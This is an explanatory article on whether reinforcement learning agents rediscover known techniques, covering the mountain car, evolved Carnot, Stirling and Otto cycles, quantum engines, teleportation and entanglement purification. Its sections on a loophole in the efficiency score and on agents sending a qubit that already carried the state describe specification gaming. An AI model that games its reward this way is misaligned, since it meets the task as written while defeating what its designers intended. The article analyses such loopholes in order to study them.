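# Whether reinforcement learning agents discover known scientific techniques without being told

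## What does it mean to discover a known technique without being told?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for how well it did, and changes its behaviour to increase its total score. Some of these programs have arrived at techniques that people or animals already used. They have run a simulated heat engine through the Carnot cycle, the most efficient cycle that thermodynamics allows between a hot body and a cold one. They have put together the steps of quantum teleportation, which transfers the state of one particle to another without sending the particle itself. They have also learned dynamic soaring, the albatross's way of drawing energy from wind that blows faster higher up. Whether these results count as discoveries depends on what the designers built into the task beforehand.

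### How an agent learns

The agent is the program that chooses actions, and the environment is the real or simulated system in which it acts. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (some numbers describing the environment), picks an action, and gets a reward, which is a single number defined by the designers. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, essentially a large formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. A reinforcement learning agent has a goal but no worked examples. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey for physicists, contrasts this with the other main kinds of machine learning: supervised learning, which works from examples labelled with the right answer, and unsupervised learning, which has no explicit goal.

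The agent's target is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come. Designers often discount the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and at γ = 0 only the next reward counts. The discount factor matters because many techniques worth rediscovering involve a loss now for a gain later. The agent then faces credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a later reward.

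The agent starts by acting more or less at random. In the most common kind of training, it runs its policy for a while, compares the return that followed each action with the return it had predicted, and adjusts its network's weights slightly to make the better actions more probable and the worse ones less probable. The gradient, which is the slope of the expected return with respect to each weight, gives the direction of the adjustment. Training repeats this process on the same network thousands or millions of times. A related family of methods estimates the return from each action in each situation and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

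Evolutionary methods test a population of policies. Each policy runs through one or more complete trials, then altered copies of the high scorers replace the low scorers. This selection uses only the total score and ignores which actions raised it, so it can waste a lot of information, but it works well when the agent sees only part of its environment. Either way, the agent has to try actions that do not currently look best. *Computations of the slice genus and the unknotting number of links* (2026), a mathematics paper that uses reinforcement learning on knots, calls this trade-off between exploring and exploiting a core challenge of the method.

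### The mountain car

A toy problem makes it possible to follow a technique from the physics to the policy. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill, with an engine too weak to drive straight up. Andrew Moore introduced the problem in 1990, in a doctoral thesis at Cambridge. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the version in a standard library of test environments, has simple rules. The agent observes two numbers, the position x and the velocity v. It can push left (a = −1), coast (a = 0) or push right (a = +1). At every step the simulator computes

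new v = v + 0.001·a − 0.0025·cos(3x)

new x = x + new v

The bottom of the valley is at about x = −0.52, the flag is at 0.5, and a wall at −1.2 stops the car. Each trial begins with the car at rest between −0.6 and −0.4. The engine changes the speed by at most 0.001 per step, while the steepest part of the slope reduces it by 0.0025.

Energy bookkeeping shows what will work. Let

E = v²/2 + (0.0025/3)·sin(3x)

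where the first term stands for motion and the second for height. Over one step the contributions of the slope cancel, to a good approximation, and E changes by 0.001·a·v. So the engine adds energy whenever it pushes the way the car is already moving and removes energy whenever it pushes the other way. It makes no difference whether the car is heading for the flag or away from it.

The climb to the flag from rest at the bottom takes about 0.00166 units of energy. Full throttle over the 1.02 units of distance to the flag would supply only 0.00102, so the car stalls well short, at roughly x = −0.24. If it then pushes left while rolling back, it crosses the valley and just reaches the wall on the far side, where its height gives it about 0.0012 units of energy. The run from there to the flag is 1.7 long and adds another 0.0017, for a total of 0.0029, far more than the climb requires. Backing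 up helps because the engine adds energy over the whole distance, backwards as well as forwards. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states the solution as a rule in which the car accelerates in its current direction of travel and chooses at random when its velocity is zero.

The reward does not specify that the car should rock back and forth to climb the hill. The agent loses one point per step, and the trial ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps. An agent that sits at the bottom for the whole trial scores −200, and so does one that swings nearly to the top and runs out of time. Speed, height and energy are not part of the score. If the agent considered only the immediate reward (γ = 0), it would have nothing to learn, since every action loses one point. The technique comes from the shape of the valley.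 *Adaptive Variants of Optimal Feedback Policies* (2021) compared policies for hills of different steepness and found that the car mostly just drives forward on the gentle hill and has to rock back and forth only on the steep one.

An agent can discover the technique from the step penalty alone. Richard Sutton showed this in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (1996) with an agent that had no model of the car's physics. In the run he illustrated, the agent took no deliberately random actions, and its estimates of future reward all started at zero, which is too optimistic in a task where every step loses a point. The agent therefore came to rate states it had visited below those it had not, and it kept moving on to new ones. In a valley, the unvisited states are mostly those with more height or more speed, so exploring this way tends to build up the car's energy even before the car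 has first reached the flag. The learning method happened to suit the problem, since the reward itself did not favor height or speed.

### Scoring well, being recognised, knowing why

An agent rediscovers a technique when it learns one that people or animals already used, without being shown or told about it. An agent that solves the mountain car task is a modest example. But the word "rediscovery" can refer to achievements of quite different significance, and accounts of particular cases often conflate them.

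Training checks only whether a behaviour scores well. A fixed list of throttle settings, played open loop (without looking at the observations), can bring the car to the flag from the one starting point the list was made for. A closed-loop policy, which chooses each action from the current position and velocity, may earn exactly the same score from that point, so one cannot tell from the score alone whether the agent has memorised a sequence or learned a usable skill.

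People decide afterwards whether an agent's behaviour matches a known technique. This is unusually easy to judge in Go. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind presented in 2017, learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints an account of the training that David Silver, who worked on the program, gave in a later interview. By his account, over 40 days the system arrived at the joseki, the corner sequences that human players had refined over many centuries, and then began to drop some of them in favour of its own. This is a participant's recollection and includes no count. Still, a joseki is a definite sequence of moves, so any strong player can tell whether it has appeared on the board. A swimmer's stroke or a glider's path is less precisely defined, so somebody has to decide how close a resemblance is close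 enough.

An agent can also use a technique without knowing why it works. The energy calculation for the car explains why rocking works, and anyone who has followed it can predict that rocking would waste time on a gentle hill. The policy doesn't need that explanation. A table that pairs each position and velocity with a throttle setting can get the car to the flag, and none of its entries has to represent energy.

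### How designers give the answer away

The hard part of the definition is "without being told." The agent gets no explicit instructions, but designers choose every part of its task, and when the technique is already known, they usually have it in mind as they choose. Any help they build into the task, deliberately or not, is guidance.

*Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) measured how much hints help an agent solve the mountain car task. In this version the agent can push with any strength from −1 to 1, each step carries a penalty equal to the square of the push, and reaching the flag earns 100 points. A standard learning algorithm reached the flag in one run out of ten. In the other nine, the car settled at the bottom of the valley, where standing still carries no penalty. Adding a bonus for being closer to the flag raised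 the number of successful runs to two. A bonus for pushing in the direction of travel raised it to four in one form and to all ten in another. With only ten runs each, the difference between one success and two could be chance, but the difference between one and ten is unlikely to be.

The mathematics of these bonuses explains why the hint about distance did so little. It has the form

F = γφ(next state) − φ(current state)

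where φ is a score that the designers attach to each state. When the discounted bonuses of an endless run are added up, every intermediate term cancels and only −φ(starting state) remains, which no action can change. The bonus therefore leaves the ranking of policies exactly as it was. It alters only what the agent meets with along the way, and a bonus for closeness charges the car for backing up at the very moments when it needs to. For the successful hint, Xiao and colleagues let φ depend on the action too, and set it to 1 whenever a·v is positive. That is the condition for gaining energy derived above. An agent that learns to rock the car under such a reward has learned something, but its designers had already written the technique down in one line of code.

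A reward is the most visible place for guidance. There are at least five:

- The reward can pay for the technique directly, as in a variant of the mountain car in *Solving the scalarization issues of Advantage-based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), where the agent earns the change in the car's total energy at every step.
- A restricted menu of actions can leave little else to find: for a task of comparing two objects by sight, *Boosting Reinforcement Learning in 3D Visuospatial Tasks Through Human-Informed Curriculum Design* (2025) replaced free movement, with over 500 million possible states, by fixed viewpoints with between 12 and 192.
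- Observations can supply the one quantity on which the technique depends, and because the mountain car's agent can read its own velocity, the whole solution comes down to copying the sign of an input.
- The training schedule can lead the agent through the task in stages, either by a curriculum, which *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) describes as a progression from simpler environments to more complex ones, or by convenient starting points, such as the randomly chosen states from which Sutton's trials began.
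- Prior data can contain the technique already, which is why *AgentGarten* (2026) warns against a direct comparison between language-model agents, which start out with knowledge of objects and tools, and the hide-and-seek players that OpenAI trained from scratch, which took about 25 million episodes to build shelters and 100 million to use ramps.

Guiding an agent is legitimate, and much of robotics depends on it. Roboticists call it environment shaping. In *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) ran an ablation on a set of standard simulated robot tasks, removing one kind of help at a time. A robot hand manipulating an object scored 38,777 with all the help in place. It scored 21,530 when its actions were raw motor commands, 2,114 when its observations were the simulator's unprocessed state, and 0 when it was rewarded only for the task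 itself. A walking humanoid lost less than a third of its score with the bare reward, but its score fell to zero with the unprocessed observations. A plain reward is therefore weak evidence that an agent worked something out alone, since the decisive help may be in what the agent can see or do.

### Why test with techniques that people already know

When a technique is already known, someone can check whether the agent has found it. For the car, a page of arithmetic shows which pushes add energy. Other fields have exact solutions, theoretical limits on efficiency, or records of what birds and athletes do. *Reinforcement Learning for Active Matter* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of work on self-propelled particles, describes a simulated particle that learned to steer towards a target through force fields and currents. In the simpler set-ups, its paths reproduced solutions theorists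 had already derived. It also coped with random landscapes, where classical path-planning methods often fail. Its agreement with theory in the easy cases is some reason to take the results in the hard ones seriously.

When an agent scores highly with an unfamiliar strategy, there is no known answer to check it against. The strategy may be a new technique, or it may be specification gaming, where the agent earns its reward by satisfying the task as written but not as intended. Known techniques avoid much of this doubt, but the person who can recognise the right answer is usually the person who designed the task, and may have built hints into it. For example, a designer who already knows how to rock a car out of a valley is likely to think of letting the agent read the car's velocity.

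## Can an agent find the Carnot cycle from an efficiency score?

A heat engine takes heat from a hot body, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to a cold body. Its efficiency is the work it delivers divided by the heat it takes from the hot side. In 1824 Sadi Carnot showed that this ratio has a ceiling, which depends only on the two temperatures (in kelvin):

η_max = 1 − T_c/T_h

With a hot reservoir at 500 K and a cold one at 300 K, an engine's efficiency cannot exceed 1 − 300/500 = 0.4. A higher score from an agent's engine would indicate a mistake in the set-up.

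### Three cycles

Imagine a gas in a cylinder with a piston. The gas does work as it expands, and compressing it costs work. Hot gas pushes harder than cold gas, so an engine comes out ahead if it expands the gas hot and compresses it cold. It can change the gas in three basic ways. An isothermal process keeps the gas in contact with a reservoir, at constant temperature. An adiabatic process insulates the gas, so that compression warms it and expansion cools it. An isochoric process holds the piston still while the gas heats up or cools down. The classic cycles are different combinations of these:

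| Cycle | Compression | Heating | Expansion | Cooling | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnot | isothermal at T_c | adiabatic compression | isothermal at T_h | adiabatic expansion | 0.4 |
| Stirling | isothermal at T_c | isochoric | isothermal at T_h | isochoric | 0.291 |
| Otto | adiabatic | isochoric | adiabatic | isochoric | 0.658 (limit 0.8) |

The efficiencies are for a monatomic ideal gas whose volume can change by a factor of five. The Carnot cycle reaches the limit because its gas takes in heat only at T_h and gives it off only at T_c. In the Stirling cycle, the hot reservoir also warms the gas from 300 K to 500 K, which lowers the efficiency. Real Stirling engines store and reuse some of the heat from the cooling stroke, and a perfect store would bring them up to the Carnot limit. The Otto cycle needs a hotter source, here 1,500 K, because adiabatic compression alone heats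 the gas from 300 K to 877 K. In a petrol engine, igniting the compressed fuel replaces contact with a hot reservoir (University of Manchester lecture notes).

### Breeding an engine

Beeler, Yahorau and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing thermodynamic trajectories using evolutionary and gradient-based reinforcement learning*, put a neural network in charge of a simulated engine of this kind. They extended the work in 2021. The network observes the volume and temperature of the gas and picks one of eight actions. It can compress or expand the gas adiabatically, at 500 K or at 300 K, and it can heat or cool the gas at constant volume. Each compression or expansion changes the volume by a fixed amount. The simulator then applies the textbook formulas. For example, an isothermal expansion at T_h from volume V₁ to V₂ does work equal to

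N·k_B·T_h·ln(V₂/V₁)

and draws the same amount of heat, where N is the number of atoms and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. A trajectory lasts 200 steps. Its score is the total work so far divided by the total heat so far from the hot reservoir, taken at whichever point on the trajectory that ratio is highest.

Training began with 100 networks with random weights. In each generation, Beeler and colleagues ran all of them, kept the 25 with the highest scores and replaced the other 75 with copies of those 25, adding a small random number to every weight in the copies. The first networks' efficiencies were far below the Carnot limit. After about 100 generations, the best networks matched the efficiency of the Carnot cycle to four decimal places, and plots of pressure against volume showed its four strokes in the right order. The score had no term for any cycle and did not even require the gas to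 return to its starting point.

The engine has to compress the gas by a factor of (500/300)^1.5, or about 2.15, to warm it adiabatically from 300 K to 500 K, and fixed volume steps rarely give exactly that ratio. Beeler and colleagues list efficiencies of 0.393, 0.398 and 0.3993 in the supplement to their first version, for steps of a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of the volume range. So the four-decimal match must refer either to the best cycle that the steps permit or to a run with finer steps. With the smallest of the three steps, the network used only part of the available volume because a smaller cycle fitted the steps better, so it had evidently learned more than to run the piston from one end stop to the other.

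Beeler's thesis, *Perpetually playing physics*, describes the method as reproducing known cycles "without prior knowledge of physics". That is true of the network, but the actions it could choose from contained a good deal of physics. They included all four Carnot strokes, and the only isothermal processes available were at the two temperatures the Carnot cycle uses. The agent still had to find the order of the strokes and the volumes at which to switch, and to learn that heating at constant volume wastes heat. An agent that could only move a piston and control the flow of heat would have had much more to discover.

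### Taking strokes away and inventing a new one

The evolved networks ran the Stirling cycle with an efficiency of 0.291 when the adiabatic actions were removed, and the Otto cycle with 0.658 when the isothermal ones were. (The 2021 text gives the hot reservoir in the Otto run as 1,000 K, but its stated limit of 0.8 fits only the 1,500 K of the first version.) Beeler and colleagues point out that no other type of cycle is possible with these reduced sets of actions, so the agent didn't have to discover which cycle to use, only how to run it forwards and over the full range of volumes.

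In a further run with no textbook answer, Beeler and colleagues replaced the adiabatic processes with an invented, leaky version in which the gas loses two-fifths of its thermal energy to its surroundings. The networks settled on a hybrid of the Stirling and Carnot cycles. Heating the gas by leaky compression takes extra work, so it was more efficient to draw more heat from the reservoir at constant volume, as the Stirling cycle does. The best cycle depends on the size of the leak. When the leak is small, an approximate Carnot cycle is best, and as the loss approaches 100%, the hybrid turns into the Stirling cycle. This makes physical sense, although there was no independently derived optimum to compare it with.

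### A loophole in the score

Physicists define efficiency for a complete cycle, but the simulator divides work by heat for any path, including one that leaves the gas in a different state from the one it started in. If gas at 500 K and the smallest volume expands once in contact with the hot reservoir, its temperature and internal energy stay the same, so all the heat that enters comes out as work. The ratio is 1, two and a half times the Carnot limit. This breaks no law of physics, because the gas can't repeat the expansion until something compresses it. But an agent that scored 1 this way would be gaming the specification, and it would have no reason to learn the Carnot cycle.

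Whether an agent can exploit this depends on where the gas starts. Beeler and colleagues start every trajectory at the largest volume and 300 K, so the gas has no room to expand and the agent must first pay to compress it. Suppose the agent compresses the gas at 300 K to the smallest volume, heats it to 500 K, expands it fully and stops there. In units where N·k_B = 1, the compression costs 483, the heating draws 300 from the hot reservoir, and the expansion draws 805 and delivers 805 of work. The score is

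(805 − 483)/(300 + 805) = 0.291

which is exactly the efficiency of the Stirling cycle. Skipping the final cooling stroke gains nothing.

A more general argument covers every other path. Let A = U − T_c·S, where U is the internal energy of the gas and S its entropy. A is the free energy relative to the cold reservoir, and it measures how much work the gas could still give up on its own. The first and second laws of thermodynamics together imply

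W ≤ η_max·Q − (A_end − A_start)

where W is the work done and Q the heat drawn from the hot reservoir. An open path can therefore beat the Carnot limit only by ending with less free energy than it started with. For an ideal gas, A is lowest at temperature T_c and the largest volume allowed, precisely the state in which the simulator starts. The gas has no free energy to spend, so no path of any kind can score above 0.4. The starting state closes the loophole.

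This protection seems to have been accidental. Beeler and colleagues write that the initial volume and temperature are unimportant as long as they are consistent, but both matter a great deal for this score. The first version also excluded scores from early in the trajectory and penalised a policy that left the engine stuck at one volume, but neither safeguard would have been enough if the gas had started at a small volume and a high temperature. The agent could have expanded it once at 500 K, then alternated adiabatic compressions and expansions for the rest of the trial. The volume would have kept changing while no more heat came in, and the ratio would have returned to 1 after every pair of strokes.

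### Why gradient training stopped at the Stirling cycle

Whether evolving networks counts as reinforcement learning depends partly on the definition. Beeler and colleagues call their method gradient-free reinforcement learning, which is accurate if the term covers any learning by trial and error from a score. But efficiency is a ratio of two totals and doesn't break down into rewards for single steps, so the method doesn't assign credit to individual steps. Someone who considers credit assignment essential to reinforcement learning would call the method an evolutionary search for a policy.

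Beeler and colleagues used a gradient-based method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO has to estimate future reward from the current observation, and volume and temperature alone are not enough for this. The gas returns to its starting volume and temperature whether it completes a Carnot cycle forward, with an efficiency of 0.4, or in reverse, with an efficiency of −0.4, so the network would receive the same input in both cases.

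To tell them apart, the designers added two observations, a heat budget and a work budget. The heat budget is the heat the engine may still draw from the hot reservoir. The work budget is the work the agent can use for compression, and any work the engine produces is added to it. The simulator blocks any step that would exceed either budget. The designers also changed the reward to the net work at the end of the trajectory, because an efficiency reward would be the same for one cycle as for ten. Since the heat supply is capped, the agent gets the most work by using that heat efficiently.

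PPO trained for two million steps. Its best policy, at about 250,000 steps, ran the Stirling cycle twice, and efficiency fell from then on. The energy accounts of ideal cycles, in the same units as before, help to explain why it never found the Carnot cycle:

| | Heat drawn | Work done |
|---|---|---|
| One Carnot cycle | 422 | 169 |
| One Stirling cycle | 1,105 | 322 |
| Five Carnot cycles | 2,108 | 843 |
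| Two Stirling cycles | 2,209 | 644 |

A single Stirling cycle does nearly twice as much work as a single Carnot cycle, so it looks better until the heat budget starts to run out. Five Carnot cycles would do more work than two Stirling cycles on slightly less heat. But small changes to a Stirling trajectory lower the reward, and the agent gains only if it replaces a whole Stirling cycle with several Carnot cycles. Beeler and colleagues suggest that the agent was stuck at this local maximum. They also suggest that its performance later declined because its estimates of future reward had been fitted to a single path, so it could not use them to get back when random exploration pushed it off that path.

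The evolved networks had an easier task than PPO, so the comparison doesn't show that evolution is the better method. In their task, the same volume and temperature always led to the same action, so a policy that completed one cycle would repeat it automatically. When the observations also include budgets, each repetition looks new and the agent has to learn it separately. Beeler and colleagues tried evolution on this harder version, and it did worse than PPO, completing one Stirling cycle but failing to finish a second. They could have helped PPO by rewarding each correct stroke of the Carnot cycle, but they rejected this because it requires knowing the answer beforehand.

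### Quantum engines and the price of speed

The engines discussed so far run infinitely slowly. An engine at exactly the Carnot limit delivers no power, because heat must flow across vanishingly small temperature differences. Erdman and Noé (2021), in *Identifying optimal cycles in quantum thermal machines with reinforcement-learning*, trained agents to maximize power instead. Their simplest engine replaces the gas with a quantum system with two energy levels. The agent is not given a cycle to follow. At each step it sets the gap between the levels and connects the system to a hot bath, a cold bath or neither. It learns with soft actor-critic, a gradient-based algorithm that adds a bonus for varied actions.

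Theorists had already shown that this engine produces the most power when it switches between the baths as fast as possible and always stays connected to one of them. The agent found a cycle with the same structure. Its settings for the energy gap were off by about 0.05, but the cycle's power almost reached the theoretical bound, because many slightly different cycles produce nearly as much power. This is a stronger test of rediscovery than the Otto run with the restricted menu, because the agent could have produced many other cycles.

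The second engine consists of particles in a bowl-shaped trap whose stiffness the agent controls. Earlier researchers had optimised an Otto cycle for it by fixing two stiffness settings and tuning the duration of each stroke. Erdman and Noé's agent got more power, even when confined to the same range of stiffness, and more still with a wider range. Its cycle resembles the Otto cycle but changes the stiffness while the system is exchanging heat with a bath, whereas the Otto cycle does these things one after the other. The agent had surpassed a known technique, at least on power, though only the timing of that Otto cycle had been optimised.

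The agent's largest gain was in a refrigerator built from a superconducting circuit, where it reached a cooling power of 10.8 × 10⁻⁴ in the model's units, compared with 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ for the best previous cycle. The agent added a pause, about a quarter of the cycle long, during which the circuit was almost disconnected from both baths. The pause let the refrigerator run five times faster while moving roughly the same heat per cycle. The old cycle would have heated the cold side at that speed.

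The open-path loophole also exists for these engines. The reward at each step is the net heat that flows in from the baths, which equals the work only if the system returns to its starting state. An agent judged on a few steps could score well just by letting the system warm up. Erdman and Noé closed the loophole with a long horizon, using a discount factor of 0.995 or 0.998. Warming the system adds only a limited amount of reward, so over many steps the agent gets more reward by repeating a cycle. The long horizon also helps with credit assignment. In the trap engine, the system has to lose heat to the cold bath for about 20 steps, with negative reward throughout, before the agent can get positive reward from the hot bath.

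*Pareto-optimal cycles for power, efficiency and fluctuations of quantum heat engines* (Erdman, Rolandi and colleagues, 2022) later tested the same approach on a problem that theory only partly covers. It proved that very fast Otto cycles are the best for any balance between power and wasted energy in a small quantum-dot engine, and the agent found these cycles where the proof applied. When the reward also penalised fluctuations in power, the best cycles changed abruptly and became much longer. Both studies gave the agent the full state of the simulated system, which experimenters can't simply measure in a laboratory. Erdman and Noé list removing this requirement as future work.

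### Learned engines in 2025 and 2026

Real power plants consist of compressors, turbines and heat exchangers, and engineers have to decide how to connect them. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Automated co-design of high-performance thermodynamic cycles via graph-based hierarchical reinforcement learning*, used two programs to do this. A manager, trained with PPO, adds connections between components one at a time, and a worker finds the best pressures and flows for the resulting design. The rules for a valid design require closed loops, each with components that raise and lower the pressure and others that add and remove heat, so an open path is impossible. These rules are partly hand-written and supply much of the engineering. Still, random search produced valid engines less than 0.06% of the time, while the trained manager did so about 83% of the time. To keep the manager from losing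 good designs, as PPO had done with the Stirling cycle, the researchers recorded the best ones during training and rewarded the manager for reproducing them.

The system found 26 engine cycles that use carbon dioxide as the working fluid, five of which were already known. With a heat source at 600 °C and a sink at 30 °C, the best reached an efficiency of 0.413, compared with a Carnot limit of 0.65. In their abstract, Li and colleagues credit novel designs with a 133.3% improvement over the basic cycle, but the cycle that achieved it, number 13, is one of the five they list as known. Among their heat pumps, two known designs and two new ones tie for the best performance under the mildest conditions, and a known design leads or ties for the lead in all three conditions. The evidence that the system rediscovers known designs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves on them.

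Other recent work concerns engines that run on information. A Szilard engine measures where a particle is and uses the result to extract work from its random thermal motion. This does not violate the second law once the information is accounted for. *Machine-learning-derived protocols for information-based work extraction from active particles* (2025) evolved networks to control such an engine with self-propelled particles, and they extracted significantly more work than simple stepwise control. Different training runs gave almost the same work but somewhat different protocols, so a good score did not identify a single technique. *Work Extraction via Backward Motion in Optimal Closed-Loop Stochastic Control* (2026) trained an agent in the laboratory, directly on a microscopic particle held by laser light, so the physics did not depend on a simulator. The first task has an exact mathematical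 solution to compare with what the agent learned.

*A neural-network Maxwell's demon learns cold damping for work extraction* (Whitelam, Ciliberto and Bellon, 2026) reports the clearest new rediscovery. Like the Carnot study, which Whitelam also worked on, it uses an evolutionary method. The simulated system is a tiny vibrating cantilever at 295 K, which behaves like a mass on a spring. The network moves the centre of the spring at short intervals and is scored on the average power it extracts. In theory, this power cannot exceed k_B·T per relaxation time, which is the time the cantilever takes to exchange its energy with its surroundings.

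The network found different strategies depending on what it could observe. Given the positions of the cantilever and the spring's centre, it refined a hand-designed rule and extracted about 50% more power. Given the cantilever's velocity instead, it reached 0.98 of the theoretical maximum with a different strategy. Whitelam and colleagues plotted the network's output and found that it moved the spring's centre against the motion, by an amount roughly proportional to the velocity. When they put this rule into the equation of motion, the result described a cantilever with much stronger damping and an effective temperature of about 4 K. This is cold damping, a method physicists already use to cool small oscillators. The network found it while maximising work, with no reward for cooling. A plain linear rule, which sets the spring's centre at −7 times the velocity in the model's units, extracts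 essentially the same power. As with the mountain car, once the agent could observe velocity, most of the remaining technique was a simple response to it.

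## Can agents find the standard protocols of quantum technology?

In quantum communication, a sequence of operations usually either delivers a quantum state or ruins it. An agent rewarded only for success therefore gets no signal when it comes close, whereas an agent optimizing a heat engine gets a slightly higher score for every small improvement.

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state is a pair of numbers (a, b), and a measurement gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². Measurement also destroys the original state, so nobody can read a and b off a single qubit and send them as ordinary data. Gates change a qubit without measuring it. The X gate swaps a and b, the Z gate reverses the sign of b, and the Hadamard gate, H, converts a difference in sign into one that a measurement can detect. The CNOT gate acts on two qubits and flips the second if the first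 is 1. Two qubits are entangled if neither has a state of its own. In the standard example, a Bell pair, each qubit gives 0 or 1 at random, but the two results always agree.

### Teleportation

In *Machine learning for long-distance quantum communication*, Wallnöfer, Melnikov and colleagues (2020) gave agents the task of transferring an unknown state to a receiver without sending the qubit that holds it. The sender has that qubit, A′, and a second one, A, which forms a Bell pair with the receiver's qubit, B. The agent has ten possible actions. It can apply a Hadamard gate or a phase gate to any of the three qubits, measure any of them, or apply a CNOT from A′ to A. The phase gate is P in one version of the task and T in the other. It takes two P gates or four T gates to make a Z, but T completes a universal gate set, which can approximate any quantum operation. Each trial lasts at most 50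 actions, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if B ends up in the unknown state and 0 otherwise.

A sequence might work for one input state but fail for others. To rule this out, the simulator entangles A′ with an extra reference qubit and rewards the agent only if that entanglement transfers perfectly to B, which guarantees that the sequence works for every input.

The learning method, projective simulation, works much like a lookup table. The agent observes its actions and measurement results so far in the trial. For each history, it stores a weight for every available action, and a higher weight makes the action more likely. When a trial succeeds, the agent raises the weights of the choices that led to the success, with the largest increases for the most recent choices.

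Wallnöfer and colleagues trained 500 agents for each gate set. The average number of actions per trial fell from 50 and levelled off, but the agents ended up with four sequences instead of one. All four start with a CNOT from A′ to A, an H on A′ and a measurement of both. This leaves B in one of four states, each with probability one quarter, and the two results reveal which:

| Results for A′ and A | State of B | Correction | Total actions with P | Total actions with T |
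|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (a, b) | none | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 0 | (a, −b) | Z | 6 | 8 |
| 0, 1 | (b, a) | X | 8 | 10 |
| 1, 1 | (−b, a) | X, then Z | 10 | 14 |

This is the quantum teleportation protocol that Charles Bennett and five colleagues published in 1993. It needs a closed-loop policy because the right correction depends on which of the four measurement outcomes occurs.

Wallnöfer and colleagues calculate that trying every 14-step sequence would take at least 7¹⁴ attempts, or about 680 billion, while the agents needed a few hundred thousand trials. The comparison overstates the difficulty because, as they also point out, B needs no correction one time in four, and then four actions are enough. Random choices would produce those four actions about once in 6,500 trials. After that, the agent has the start of all four sequences and only needs to find the corrections.

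In the Carnot study, the agent could choose each stroke of the cycle as a ready-made action. Here the actions are general-purpose gates, and the agent had to assemble the central step, a joint measurement of A′ and A, from simpler operations, which makes this the stronger rediscovery. But the designers supplied the Bell pair, and the idea of using one for teleportation is a large part of what Bennett and his colleagues discovered.

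### What happened without the Bell pair

Wallnöfer and colleagues also tried leaving out the Bell pair. The sender had A′ and two blank qubits, and the agent could send a blank qubit to the receiver but not A′ itself. The agents quickly found a solution that differed from Bennett's teleportation protocol. They applied a CNOT from A′ to one blank qubit and an H to A′, sent that qubit to the receiver, and measured A′. If the result was 1, a Z on the received qubit restored the state. This method uses one blank qubit and one measurement, while the standard protocol uses two of each.

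The researchers call this a loophole and cite it as an example of why tasks need careful specification. The agents obeyed the rule against sending A′, but the CNOT had already spread the unknown state onto the qubit they did send. This fits the definition of specification gaming. It was also a rediscovery, since physicists had described the same trick in 2000 and called it one-bit teleportation.

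To get the standard protocol, the designers barred the agents from touching A′ until they had sent another qubit, and allowed them to send only one. The agents then made a Bell pair from the two blank qubits, sent half of it and continued as before. Training took about 93 hours of computing, compared with less than one hour for the version with the loophole. In practice, the standard protocol has the advantage that if the channel damages half of a Bell pair, the sender can discard the pair and try again, whereas in one-bit teleportation the channel would damage the unknown state itself. The simulated channel was perfect, so the reward did not favor the longer method.

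In their review *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology*, Bukov and Marquardt (2026) make a common argument for using reinforcement learning in physics, which is that agents that learn without a model of the system need no prior knowledge of it and therefore produce unbiased strategies. Wallnöfer and colleagues' agents also had no model, but which of two known protocols they found depended on one rule about when they could act on A′.

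### Purification and repeaters

Real channels do damage Bell pairs. The fidelity of a pair, F, measures how close it is to perfect (F = 1), and purification sacrifices one imperfect pair to improve another. Wallnöfer and colleagues gave 100 agents two pairs with F = 0.73 and a menu of 16 actions, all local to one side or the other. The agent had to say what to do after every possible measurement result and which results to accept. The simulator then ran the finished protocol for ten rounds, feeding the output of each into the next, and computed a reward proportional to

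(p₁p₂…p₁₀)^(1/10) · ΔF

where pᵢ is the chance that round i succeeds and ΔF is the total gain in fidelity.

In all the successful protocols, each side applies a CNOT from its half of the first pair to its half of the second, then measures the second. If the two results agree, the sides keep the first pair, which is probably better than before. Starting from a fidelity of 0.73, with the errors spread evenly, one round raises the fidelity to about 0.77. A second identical round would lower it to 0.68, because one kind of error goes undetected and builds up. Rotating the qubits between rounds lets the second round catch that error and raises the fidelity to 0.88 instead. An agent scored on a single round would have had no reason to add the rotation.

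The best protocol the agents found includes a rotation and matches the reward of DEJMPS, a 1996 protocol named after the initials of its six inventors. DEJMPS rotates the two sides in opposite directions, while the agents' version rotates them in the same direction, which takes fewer actions with the gates provided. After an even number of rounds the two protocols are equivalent, but after an odd number the agents' version yields a different type of Bell pair, one whose measurement results always disagree. Other agents used a slightly worse rotation, or accepted only one of the two matching results, which halved their success rate. The designers had also guided the agents indirectly by trying several equivalent gate sets and keeping the one that gave the best results.

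Purification can't improve a pair that has become too noisy. A quantum repeater avoids this problem by dividing the distance into short links. A station between two links can join their pairs by entanglement swapping, which is teleportation applied to a qubit that is half of a pair. This leaves the two outer stations entangled. Hans Briegel and Wolfgang Dür, who both worked on the learning study, proposed the repeater with two colleagues in 1998.

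For the smallest repeater, with two links, the agents worked with whole protocols instead of gates. They could purify either short pair, purify the long pair, or swap at the middle station, so they only had to discover the order and number of steps. The links started at F = 0.75, the target was 0.9, and the reward was higher when fewer pairs were consumed. The best of 128 agents matched the known solution, which is to purify the short pairs a few times before joining them.

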